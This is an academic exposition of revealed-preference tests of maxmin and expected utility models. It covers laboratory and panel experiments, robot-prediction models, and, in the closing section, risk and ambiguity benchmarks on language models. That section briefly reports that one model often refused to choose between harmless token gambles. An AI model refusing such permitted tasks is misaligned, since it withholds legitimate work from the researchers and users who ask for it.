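Chambers and colleagues also have a test that allows for risk aversion but handles only two states at a time. If an investor holds the best portfolio they can afford, moving a little money from one asset to the other can't help. With $\pi$ for the probability of state 1 and $u'$ for the extra utility from one more dollar, this means that

$$\frac{\pi\,u'(x_1)}{(1-\pi)\,u'(x_2)}=\frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

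Under expected utility, $\pi$ is the same for every purchase. Under maxmin expected utility, the investor uses the lowest probability of state 1 when the portfolio pays more in state 1, and the highest when it pays less. If the payoffs are equal, $\pi$ can be any value between the two. A computer searches for probabilities and a utility function that satisfy the equation for every purchase. The utility function can have any shape, as long as more money is always better and each extra dollar is worth no more than the last. For the choices to fit, people must, roughly, buy less of an asset when its relative price goes up.

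Chambers and colleagues applied this test to 129 people whom Hey and Pace had studied in York and Rome. These participants could see pink, yellow and blue balls flying around in a Bingo Blower, a glass-sided box with a fan in its base. They divided tokens between colours in 76 problems, and a ball from the blower decided what one of those problems, picked at random, would pay. Chambers and colleagues tested each person separately on six types of problem:

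| Tokens divided between | Choices per person | Share who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Colours 2 and 3 | 14 | 5.4% |
| Colours 3 and 1 | 15 | 3.1% |
| Colours 1 and 2 | 12 | 7.0% |
| Colour 1 and the other two | 9 | 7.8% |
| Colour 2 and the other two | 14 | 3.9% |
| Colour 3 and the other two | 12 | 5.4% |

So only four to ten people passed each test. Expected utility is a special case of maxmin expected utility, so it can't fit more people's choices. Chambers and colleagues call the finding preliminary, but suggest that decision theorists' attempts to account for experimental behaviour do little to explain these data.

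The test is a little too strict for the problems in the top half of the table. When people divide tokens between two colours, the third colour is still possible and pays nothing. With three states, a genuine maxmin investor may need more than two priors to evaluate the portfolios. The test doesn't have this flaw when people divide the tokens between one colour and the other two, and the pass rates for those problems are about as low.

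### A laboratory and a national panel

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, designed an experiment for tests of this kind. Participants faced 20 budgets, and on each they divided 100 tokens between two accounts that paid out in different events. For instance, tokens might be worth 36 cents each if a chip from a bag was blue and 24 cents each if it was yellow or red. Someone who put 30 tokens on blue would receive \$10.80 for a blue chip and \$16.80 for any other.

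Every question had three states. In half of the questions, one account paid in state 1 and the other in states 2 and 3. In the other half, one account paid in states 1 and 2 and the other in state 3. To pass, a participant needed beliefs that explained the choices in both halves. The researchers used simulations to choose budgets that would give the tests more *power*, meaning a better chance of rejecting a false model.

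In the laboratory, 127 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, did two versions of the task. In one, the states were the chip colours in a bag of 30 chips, mixed in unknown proportions. In the other, participants saw a chart of a simulated stock price and bet on whether it would rise sharply, fall sharply or do neither. Members of the Understanding America Study, a national survey panel, also did the stock version. Of the 764 who completed it, the main analysis covers the 501 who used a desktop or laptop, because the task was hard to follow on smaller screens. The sums for the panel were ten times as large, but only four randomly selected people received a payment based on their choices.

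| | People | Fit some utility function | Fit expected utility | Fit maxmin expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, stock | 127 | 58.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Laboratory, bag | 127 | 66.9% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Panel, stock | 501 | 44.3% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

Two students passed each test in the bag version, and nobody passed either in the stock version. In the panel, the choices of seven people fit expected utility and those of eight fit maxmin expected utility. Only one participant in the whole sample made choices that fit maxmin expected utility but not expected utility. In a 2021 revision of the paper, Echenique and colleagues still conclude that the maxmin model adds no explanatory power.

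The rest still showed patterns in their choices. The "some utility function" column shows how many people never contradicted themselves. Buying portfolio A when they could afford B, and then buying B when A was cheaper, would be a contradiction. Most people also tended to buy less of an asset when its relative price rose, but not consistently enough to fit either model. Between 40% and 62% passed a weak test of whether they ranked portfolios by a single probability distribution, although passing doesn't prove that they did.

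Another check used two consecutive questions with the same budget. In the first, one account paid in a single state. In the second, it paid in that state or another, so people should have put more tokens into it. More than 70% of the students passed, and 90% did with a margin of error of five tokens. In the panel, the figures were about 60% and 78%. Some of the failures in the panel may therefore reflect inattention or confusion, which no theory of ambiguity will explain.

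These results also limit how many people could have followed plain maximin. If the values are amounts of money, a maximin investor always makes the two payouts equal, because any other portfolio on the budget has a lower worst payout. An expected utility investor could make the same choices on a finite number of budgets if their utility function bent sharply enough at each payout. Anyone who always made the payouts exactly equal would therefore have passed the expected utility test. Nobody passed in the laboratory's stock version, so nobody there followed plain maximin exactly. At most two students did in the bag version, and at most seven people did in the panel.

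Many of the students' choices clustered around equal payouts, which Echenique and colleagues say could reflect ambiguity aversion. Plain maximin seems to describe this tendency, but it isn't the rule the students followed.

### The same people in front of two bags

Participants also answered three questions about a simpler choice. One bag held 10 orange and 10 green chips, and another held 20 chips in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Each person picked a colour and then chose which bag to bet on. In one question, the prizes were equal. In the remaining two, one bag or the other paid a bonus of 50 cents in the laboratory or \$5 in the panel.

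In the laboratory, 44% of participants bet on the known bag in all three choices, even when they had to give up the bonus. In the panel, 26% did the same. Expected utility can't explain this. Participants picked their own colour, so they could always choose one they thought had at least an even chance of being drawn from the unknown bag, and the bonus would then make that bag the better bet. Maxmin expected utility explains these choices if the lowest probability of the chosen colour is far enough below one half.

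When people answer three simple questions, maxmin expected utility accounts for many whose choices expected utility can't explain, but when they face twenty budgets, it accounts for only one more person than expected utility does. People's ambiguity aversion when choosing between the bags was also not closely related to how well their portfolios fit expected utility.

Two differences between the tasks might explain this. People can compare the unknown bag with one that offers a known 50% chance, whereas the budgets involve no known odds. People also have far fewer chances to fail on three questions than on twenty budgets.

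### Exact tests and small mistakes

An exact test rejects people who follow a rule but sometimes make mistakes. Suppose someone always tries to make the payouts equal. Asset 1 costs twice as much as asset 2 on one budget and half as much on another. Both times, the person misses by a cent and ends up with slightly too much of the more expensive asset.

A risk-averse expected utility investor holds more of an asset that costs twice as much only if its state is at least twice as likely. This person's choices would fit only if each of the two states were at least twice as likely as the other, which is impossible. A set of priors doesn't help, because the lowest probability of each state would have to be at least 2/3. Without the two mistakes, the person would have passed both tests.

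This mistake looks more or less serious depending on how we measure it. One common measure, the *critical cost efficiency index*, is based on how much the budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions between purchases disappear, and a score of 1 means there are none. A slip of a cent gives a score of almost 1. The averages in this experiment were 0.98 and 0.99 in the laboratory and 0.97 in the panel. But this index only measures how close people come to fitting some utility function.

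For expected utility and maxmin expected utility, Echenique and colleagues instead suppose that people misperceive prices, and they find the smallest misperception that would explain all of a person's choices. For the person who missed by a cent, relative prices would have to be wrong by a factor of four between the two budgets.

The average scores on this measure were:

| | Expected utility | Maxmin expected utility |
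|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, stock | 0.851 | 0.845 |
| Laboratory, bag | 0.763 | 0.761 |
| Panel, stock | 0.892 | 0.889 |

The scores appear to be natural logarithms of the factor. If so, relative prices would have to be off by a factor of 2 to 2.5 to explain a typical person's choices, because the median score was 0.6931 for the bag, the logarithm of 2, and 0.9163 for the panel, the logarithm of 2.5. Allowing for many priors hardly reduces that factor.

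The comparison may be a little unfair to maxmin expected utility, however. A worst-case model ought to best suit people who stay close to equal payouts, but a slip of a cent can make them look far from both models. Echenique and colleagues found high scores among people who chose nearly equal payouts and didn't respond to prices. A measure of how much money each person missed by would penalize such small slips less.

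### Whether the experiments could tell the models apart

Defenders of maxmin expected utility can also reply that these designs give it little chance to fit choices better than expected utility does. Each question has only two payoffs, and the observer can choose any risk-averse utility function. With two purchases, any pair of choices that fits maxmin expected utility also fits expected utility. The observer can replace the lowest and highest probabilities with a single one in between, and make up the difference by choosing a utility function in which the value of extra money falls faster. With more purchases, maxmin expected utility can fit choices that expected utility cannot, but only if the prices and payoffs form particular patterns.

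A flexible utility function is a good explanation of why many priors add so little, but it doesn't explain why nearly everybody fails both tests, since it makes both easier to pass.

A portfolio experiment by Ahn, Choi, Gale and Kariv, published in 2014, has a related difficulty. As Hey and Pace describe it, there were three states, and participants knew the probability of only one. The researchers estimated each person's aversion to risk and to ambiguity using two general formulas, one smooth and one with a *kink*. A person whose formula has a kink at equal payouts keeps the payouts equal over a range of prices instead of adjusting them gradually. Maxmin expected utility can produce a kink, but so can Choquet expected utility and α-maxmin, so finding one wouldn't show that a person's choices follow maxmin in particular.

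Questions with known odds would help, because the answers would show how quickly extra money loses value for each person. Then the observer could no longer adjust the utility function to make up for a missing set of priors.

Demuynck and Staner (2024) relaxed some of the tests' restrictions in *A Revealed Preference Test for Choquet and Max-Min Expected Utility*. They developed a test for Choquet expected utility with ambiguity aversion and applied it to two earlier experiments. The test runs efficiently even with many purchases, as long as there aren't too many states. Any choices that fit this model also fit maxmin expected utility with a suitable set of priors, so passing the test shows a maxmin fit, but failing it doesn't rule one out.

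The assumption of risk aversion may also cause some failures. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017) have a method that allows for people who enjoy risk, and they judge models by their power and predictive success as well as pass rates. Echenique and colleagues say this method is hard to compute for expected utility when the probabilities are unknown.

### Predicting choices the model hasn't seen

A model can fail an exact test and still predict well. For each of their 129 participants, Hey and Pace picked 60 of the 76 problems at random, estimated each model's parameters from the participant's choices on those problems, and predicted the other 16 choices. To do this, they had to assume specific formulas for the utility function and for people's errors.

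Hey and Pace compared expected utility with four models that allow for ambiguity. Two of these, Choquet expected utility and α-maxmin, are already familiar. The *contraction model* averages an act's lowest expected utility over a set of priors with its expected utility at the centre of the set. *Vector expected utility*, in the version they used, is expected utility minus a multiple $\delta$ of the differences between the outcomes' utilities.

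| Model | Fit, adjusted for number of parameters (lower is better) | Average prediction error, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vector expected utility | 328.9 | 7.32 |
| Expected utility | 331.0 | 7.37 |
| α-maxmin | 336.2 | 7.34 |
| Contraction | 338.0 | 7.34 |
| Choquet expected utility | 342.1 | 7.63 |

The models' prediction errors were almost identical, with a gap of 0.31 tokens between the best and worst. The errors varied far more across participants, with a standard deviation between 4.6 and 4.9 tokens. Hey and Pace conclude that simply using expected utility loses little predictive power.

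The contraction model is a version of maxmin expected utility, though the list doesn't include maxmin expected utility by name. The average of a prior in the set and the prior at its centre is also a prior, so the model takes the worst case over a smaller set with the same centre. Hey and Pace used triangular sets, and shrinking a triangle gives another triangle, so the model needs five parameters, not the six they counted. With that correction, its score improves to about 333.9, still slightly worse than expected utility's.

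These triangles have the same form as the sets in ε-contamination, so they can't explain Ellsberg's choices. Hey and Pace admit that other shapes might give different results, but they had to pick one to estimate anything.

They also ran simulations, in which they could tell the models apart. But the simulated α-maxmin participants gave each colour a range of probabilities 50 percentage points wide, while the average estimates for the real participants imply a range of only about 9 points. The design can probably pick out someone who is very unsure of the odds, but it may have had much more trouble with the real participants.

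### Caution and optimism

The estimates pose another problem for maxmin expected utility because, on average, they lean towards optimism. In the α-maxmin model, the average weight was 0.344 on the worst case and 0.656 on the best case. In vector expected utility, the average $\delta$ was −0.02, which is slightly optimistic. That model is a form of maxmin expected utility when $\delta$ is positive, but when $\delta$ is negative it takes the highest expected utility over the priors instead of the lowest.

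Averages like these can hide large differences between people, and the weight on the worst case means little for someone whose set of priors is tiny, so comparisons for individuals are more informative. α-maxmin and vector expected utility, which both allow for optimism, each fitted significantly better than expected utility for 38% of participants. The contraction model, which allows only for caution, did so for 13% or 14%, depending on how many balls were in the blower.

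The blower with more balls held 20% pink, 30% yellow and 50% blue balls. Its proportions were harder to judge, but people didn't respond with more elaborate forms of caution. Fitting expected utility to their choices gave average estimated probabilities of 24% for pink, 35% for yellow and 42% for blue. Hey and Pace think people simplified the problem by treating the colours as closer to equally likely, which a single prior can describe.

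Other people choosing between the two bags sought ambiguity. About 30% of the panel bet on the unknown bag even when the known one paid \$5 more, and maxmin expected utility cannot explain that choice with any set of priors that treats the two colours alike. Some of them may have misread the question, since almost all the students took the known bag when it paid more. The bets also offered only gains at roughly even odds. Someone who avoids the unknown bag there might still prefer unknown odds on a long shot, or when the alternative is a known chance of losing money.

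## Predicting and explaining an agent's choices in practice

Experimenters decide what the states are and tell participants which of them are possible. Someone predicting a neighbour's or a robot's choices has to work out both. A mistake about either can make a maximin agent seem to break closure under unions, or hide a real violation.

### Choosing the states

Suppose a person hates being without a sweater on a mild but windy morning, and wears it whenever such a morning is possible. Otherwise they leave it at home if it may be hot, wear it if it may be cold, and leave it at home if it can only be mild and calm. A maximin table fits this person, because any list of instructions like this one has a table. But an observer who writes down only the temperature might get this record:

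| Temperature | What the person knows about the wind | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| cold or mild | nothing | sweater |
| mild or hot | nothing | sweater |
| cold, mild or hot | there is none | no sweater |

Without the middle column, the third choice violates closure under unions. The violation disappears once the observer splits mild weather into windy and calm.

Merging states can also hide a violation. The commuter who adds up points takes the bus when it may be calm or stormy and when it may be breezy or stormy, but cycles when all three are possible. Suppose an observer merges calm and breezy into "no storm", and sees only mornings when the commuter can't tell them apart. The observer records that the commuter cycles if there is no storm, takes the bus in a storm, and cycles if there may or may not be one. A maximin table fits all three choices. But if the commuter later rules out only a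 breeze and takes the bus, the observer has two different choices for what looks like the same information set. This suggests that the states are too coarse, though a careless commuter could produce the same record.

A new state such as wind explains the agent's choices only if it also helps predict choices that the observer hasn't seen yet. Without this requirement, the observer could fit any record by giving each surprising choice its own circumstance that was possible only on that morning, and putting those circumstances at the top of the list.

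Decision theory gives little help in choosing which states to consider, because it starts from a set that someone has already chosen. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes its subject as choice among "known unknowns" rather than "unknown unknowns". The agent may also be worried about something an observer has never thought of.

### What the agent knew

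A machine's information set can be clearly defined. Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*, count a state as possible if the machine could have its current internal condition in that state. If a robot's thermometer reads 12 degrees and is accurate to within five degrees, every temperature from 7 to 17 is possible. Anyone who knows how the sensors and memory work can do this calculation. It is much harder when the agent is a person, or a program whose memory the observer can't inspect.

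Suppose the observer never learns what the person with the sweater knew, but does learn each day's actual weather, and that the person never rules out the actual weather. With the original sweater table, only wearing the sweater on a hot day could then contradict the model. On a cold day, the person might wear it, or might leave it at home because they hadn't ruled out heat. On a mild day, they might leave it at home, or might wear it because they hadn't ruled out cold.

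If the observer also has to work out the table, the test is even weaker. Some maximin table fits the record as long as the person always did the same thing in at least one kind of weather. The observer puts that weather first on the list and makes the other action right in every other kind. Each choice can then be explained by saying that the person either knew the weather or hadn't ruled out the first kind. So a year of daily observations might hardly test the model. Asking people what they thought was possible would help a lot, but the observer would then be relying on more than choices.

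### Too many states

When states are combinations of many features, a table with one column per state can be too large to use. Artificial intelligence researchers often use influence diagrams instead, which show how decisions, uncertain features and values depend on one another. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that these diagrams can be exponentially smaller than a full table, and suggest a similarly compact representation for maximin when the value of an action is a simple function of the features, such as a sum.

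Suppose a maximin commuter loses 3 points by cycling in rain, 2 in a headwind and 4 if the main road is closed, and these losses add up. The bus always loses 5. If the commuter knows only that it is dry, the worst case for cycling is a loss of 6, so they take the bus. If they also know that the road is open, the worst case is a loss of 2, so they cycle. Because the losses add up, an observer predicting choices that depend on thirty yes-or-no features needs at most 60 numbers for each action instead of more than a billion.

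However, a sum depends on the sizes of the entries, while the original table used only their order. A sum also can't describe someone who doesn't mind either ice or darkness on its own but won't cycle when it is both icy and dark.

Proving that a policy is optimal in an influence diagram is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Brafman and Tennenholtz thought that structured maximin models would avoid this difficulty. That seems right if the agent simply knows some features and not others, because the worst case is then the sum of the worst possibilities for each feature. But the sum can be wrong if the agent also knows how the features are related. If the commuter knows that there will be either rain or a headwind but not both, adding the separate losses gives 5, which can't happen. With enough conditions linking the features, even finding one state that meets them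 all is NP-hard, so finding the worst one is too.

### Choices that are steps in a plan

Brafman and Tennenholtz recognize that closure under unions can fail even for sets that don't overlap if the agent learns something partway through a plan. For example, suppose a robot is outside a corridor that forks, with a can at the end of one branch. It can go straight in, or first look at a map that shows where the can is. The robot gets 10 points for finding the can, loses 1 for looking at the map, and loses 4 for taking the wrong branch first.

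| Plan | Can on the left | Can on the right | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go in and turn left | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Go in and turn right | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Look at the map, then go to the can | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The robot goes straight in if it knows whether the can is on the left or the right, and looks at the map if it doesn't. An observer who records only the first step sees "go in" for each of the two states and "look at the map" for their union. No maximin table for those two first steps fits this record, although the robot follows maximin exactly.

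The violation occurs because the result of going in depends on which way the robot turns next, and that depends on what it knows. The observer can fix this by treating each complete plan as a single action, as in the table, but the number of plans grows very quickly. If the robot has two options at each step and makes one of two observations after each, a ten-step plan has to cover 1,023 situations, so there are $2^{1023}$ plans. The observer also sees only the part of the plan that the robot carries out.

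In Brafman and Tennenholtz's work on action prediction, an observer who already knows the agent's goal infers from its actions which possibilities it takes seriously, then predicts what it will do next. In their example, a robot is looking for a can at A, B or C, and can recognize it from two metres away. The robot's utility falls with each metre it travels, and the observer assumes that it follows maximin. The robot sets off between A and B. It would go down the middle if it took all three places seriously, and straight to one place if it had only that one in mind. The observer therefore concludes that the robot is ignoring C, and predicts that it will keep going until it can see whether the can is at A or B. If the robot sees the can at B, the observer expects it to turn that way.

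The last step uses Brafman and Tennenholtz's assumption that, as the robot learns more, it keeps every possibility it took seriously except those the new information rules out, and adds others only if none are left. They show that for an agent with perfect memory, this amounts to ranking the starting states by plausibility. They also show that the assumption is weak. If the agent's preferences satisfy a version of the sure-thing principle, and an observer can ascribe beliefs to it at the start and after each complete surprise, then the observer can ascribe beliefs that change in this way throughout.

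Complete surprises are still a problem for prediction. If the can is at neither A nor B, the robot should go to C. But if there were a fourth place, D, its path so far would not show whether it thinks C or D more plausible, so the observer couldn't say where it would go next.

### Slips and missing choices

Taken literally, the theorem lets one contrary choice refute the model. But real agents make mistakes, and some mistakes do more damage than others.

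Suppose a maximin agent has two actions and ten states, listed from most to least decisive, with the right action alternating down the list. An observer uses the agent's 55 choices for single states and pairs of states to predict its 968 choices for larger sets. If the agent slips once, when it knows only that the state is the first or the second, the 55 choices still fit a maximin table, so the observer can't detect the slip, but 255 of the predictions are wrong. If the agent instead slips on the pair of the first and fourth states, the observer finds a cycle in which each of the first four states overrides the next and the fourth overrides the first. The observer can then tell that something went wrong, but not which of the four choices was the slip, because reversing any one of them would make the choices fit a maximin table.

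An observer can reduce the effect of slips by asking each question more than once. If the agent slips on one choice in twenty, there is a 94% chance of at least one slip among the 55 choices. If the observer asks each question five times and takes the majority answer, the chance that any of the majority answers is wrong falls to 6%. This takes 275 questions and works only if the slips are independent. A person who remembers their earlier answer may repeat the mistake.

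An observer who can't ask again can look for the table that contradicts the fewest recorded choices. Once some states are on the list, only observations that include none of them are left to explain, whatever the order of the listed states. A computer can therefore find the best list by going through every set of states that could already be on it and keeping the best score for each. Twenty states give about a million such sets, which is manageable. If every choice has the same chance of being a slip, and that chance is below one half, this table also makes the recorded choices most likely.

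The assumption of equal chances is doubtful, since people probably slip more when two options are close. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures how closely an agent follows expected utility instead of asking only whether it does. The chance of choosing option $r$ is

$$\frac{e^{\alpha V_r}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha V_j}},$$

where $V_r$ is the option's expected utility and $\alpha$ measures the agent's sensitivity to it. With $\alpha = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows it almost always picks the best option. If one of two options is better by 1 unit and $\alpha = 2$, the agent picks it 88% of the time.

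In Helzner's simulations, choices under uncertainty gave a good estimate of $\alpha$ but little information about the agent's beliefs or utilities. So an observer might learn how reliably an agent maximizes expected utility without learning much about what it wants or believes.

The formula doesn't carry over to plain maximin, which ranks options without measuring how far apart they are, so the observer can't say which choices are close. Maxmin expected utility does measure those distances, but Helzner points out that its value can bend sharply where the worst prior changes, which causes problems for the usual fitting methods. Smoothing the bends adds another parameter, whose effects are hard to separate from those of $\alpha$.

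Gaps in the record are easier to deal with. To check whether a prediction is safe, the observer can add the opposite choice to the record and look for a table again. If no table fits the extended record, every table that fits the original record makes the prediction. For example, suppose someone wears a sweater when it is cold and when it may be cold or mild, and leaves it at home when it is hot and when it may be cold or hot. These four choices don't settle what they will do with no information, because going without the sweater in mild weather might be the worst outcome. If the observer learns that they leave it at home when they know it is mild, this rules that out, and the model predicts that they will also leave it at home with no information.

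A contrary step in a longer plan is harder to interpret. Lang (2004), in *A preference-based interpretation of other agents' actions*, has an example in which someone starts at A on a network of paths and wants to reach E. The shortest route goes through C, but the person goes to F. Lang considers several assumptions that an observer might make:

| Assumption about the person | Predicted next step |
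|---|---|
| Always takes the shortest route and never reconsiders | none |
| Wants the shortest route and can correct a mistake | back to A |
| Avoids useless detours and sticks to the original plan | on to H |

All three seem reasonable before the person moves. Lang suggests assuming that people stick to their plans, and allowing for a change of mind only when no good plan fits what they have done so far. The observer can then make a prediction, but the first time the person departs from it, the observer may learn more about those assumptions than about the person.

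### Inferring beliefs when the values are known

An observer who knows the values from some other source can tell whether a choice reflects a strong dislike or a strong suspicion. Suppose a person has ranked the six possible results of wearing a sweater or leaving it at home:

| | Cold | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweater | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| No sweater | 1 | 5 | 6 |

When the weather may be cold or hot, a maximin agent with these values would leave the sweater at home, but this person wears it. If the observer were free to choose the values, a different table would fit. If the values are fixed and the person still follows a form of maximin, the only explanation is that the person ignores the possibility of heat when it may be cold.

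In 1997 Brafman and Tennenholtz turned this inference into a general test. Their agent ignores a possible state if a more plausible state is also possible, and applies maximin to the rest. An observer can conclude that state $s$ is more plausible than state $t$ if, for some actions $a$ and $b$, the agent chooses $b$ when the state may be either, even though

$$u(b,t) < \min\{u(a,s),\,u(a,t)\} \quad\text{and}\quad u(a,s) < u(b,s).$$

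The first inequality implies that a maximin agent that took $t$ into account would choose $a$, and the second implies that $b$ is the better action in $s$. In the example, $b$ is wearing the sweater, $s$ is cold and $t$ is hot.

An agent's choices then have to meet two conditions, assuming that no two entries in the table are equal:

- The "more plausible" relation never goes round in a circle.
- Suppose the agent prefers $a$ to $b$ in some information set. Leave out every state for which the set contains a more plausible one, and let $w$ be the remaining state where $b$ has its lowest value. The agent must also prefer $a$ to $b$ when it knows only that the state is $w$ or $t$, for every remaining state $t$.

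The second condition lets the observer make predictions. Suppose the person also wears the sweater when it may be cold or mild. When the person has no information about the weather, the observer leaves out heat, and the sweater's lowest remaining value is 3, in mild weather. If the person left the sweater at home in this case, the condition would require them to leave it at home when it may be cold or mild. But they wear it then, so the observer predicts that they will also wear it when they have no information.

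Brafman and Tennenholtz state that the two conditions hold exactly when some plausibility order explains the choices, but the result needs two corrections. The conditions as written don't require the agent to follow the given values even when it knows the state, so the observer has to check that separately. They can also reject a genuine agent of this kind if its plausibility order leaves some states incomparable. Suppose state 1 is more plausible than state 2, and the agent can't compare either with state 3:

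| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| $b$ | 4 | 1 | 2 |

When all three are possible, the agent ignores state 2 and chooses $a$. An observer can't tell from its choices between two states that it ignores anything, because ordinary maximin gives the same answers. The observer therefore leaves nothing out, finds that $b$ is lowest in state 2, and expects the agent to choose $a$ when the state may be 2 or 3, but it chooses $b$. The problem doesn't arise if the agent can compare every pair of states, even if it only judges them equally plausible.

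A belief inferred this way also depends on the assumed rule. Someone who maximizes expected utility and thinks heat unlikely might wear the sweater too. The observer could tell the two people apart by making the bad result much worse, for example with a large fine for wearing a sweater in the heat. Someone who ignores the possibility of heat would still wear it, but a large enough fine would make the expected utility maximizer leave it off.

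### Goals, and what an "as if" belief explains

In *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997) describe modelling an agent as a search for beliefs, preferences and a decision rule that together fit its behaviour and whatever else the observer knows. They identify a class of "goal-seeking" agents for which such a model exists. Several models may fit, so they propose two criteria for choosing between them and give conditions under which the criteria lead to a single model.

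Lang uses "goal-seeking" for agents with all-or-nothing preferences, which can help an observer infer what an agent believes. Suppose someone only wants to get home dry. The bus always keeps them dry, but cycling does so only if it doesn't rain. If they cycle, an observer who models them with maximin can infer that they don't consider rain plausible. If they take the bus, they may consider rain plausible, dry weather plausible, or both. The algorithm in Brafman and Tennenholtz's paper on action prediction selects the beliefs that require the fewest assumptions, so it would infer that someone who takes the bus considers both plausible.

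An observer can predict and explain an agent's choices this way even if nothing inside the agent resembles a belief. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) discusses a definition under which a system is an "as-if agent" relative to a theory of rationality and its settings if the system's effects on the world are roughly the decisions that the theory recommends. Even a thermostat can meet this definition. Similarly, the robot's "belief" that the can is at A or B is relative to maximin and to the utilities the observer assumed.

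Such a description may still be useful. In *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1994) argue that these models are often easier to build than models of a machine's code or physical parts. They expect the models to work for machines because people design machines for a purpose. That is a good reason to ascribe a goal to a robot whose designers told it to find a can, but a weaker reason to ascribe one to a language model, whose habits of choice come from training rather than from a written list of values.

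### Tests on language models

Programs are useful subjects because an observer can ask them the same question hundreds of times. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave language models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They asked each question 50 times and estimated the sure amount that each model treated as equal to the gamble. This was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, and they count GPT-5.6 as perfectly risk neutral.

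A maximin agent that values only the number of tokens would always take the sure amount, even 5 tokens, because the gamble can pay nothing. These averages are far from that pattern. But the experiment can't test maxmin expected utility, because that model makes the same predictions as expected utility when the odds are known.

The slips also differed between models. Mikaelson and colleagues changed the order of the options, reworded the question, and asked about the sure amounts all together or one at a time. These changes had little effect on three recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. For Claude Opus 5, asking about the amounts together instead of separately moved the estimate by about 1.5 tokens, so an observer who used only one version could mistake an effect of the wording for an attitude to risk.

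Claude Opus 5 was also more cautious than the other leading models, and its caution depended more on the subject of the choice. GPT-5.6 Sol treated most scenarios as purely numerical, even when they involved legal or moral constraints. A single model of its choices might therefore work across many subjects, while an observer of Claude Opus 5 would need a separate model for each subject. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, often refused to choose. The observer has to decide whether to treat a refusal as missing data or as a third action with its own row in the table.

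Unknown odds produced a much stronger pattern in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026). Language models chose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls, red and black in unknown proportions. Most of them picked the first urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. One method of steering the models towards sadness weakened this preference in two of them, Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B. This suggests that a description of a program's choices may stop being accurate when someone changes the program's internal state.

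Maxmin expected utility can explain a preference for the known urn, but Helzner didn't fit that model to the choices of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study used urns like Ellsberg's and a task about insurance claims to test whether the programs became less sensitive to expected utility when their outputs were sampled more randomly. It found a structured effect in two of the four combinations of program and task. The method assumes a single prior, so it can't test for ambiguity aversion.

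Indifference could also explain the urn result. If the prizes are equal and a program considers red and black equally likely in both urns, the urns have the same expected utility, and the program could pick the known one every time out of habit. Echenique and colleagues addressed this in their experiment on people by adding a small bonus to the unknown bag. If a program turned down such a bonus and chose the known urn whichever colour it could bet on, no single prior would explain its choices.
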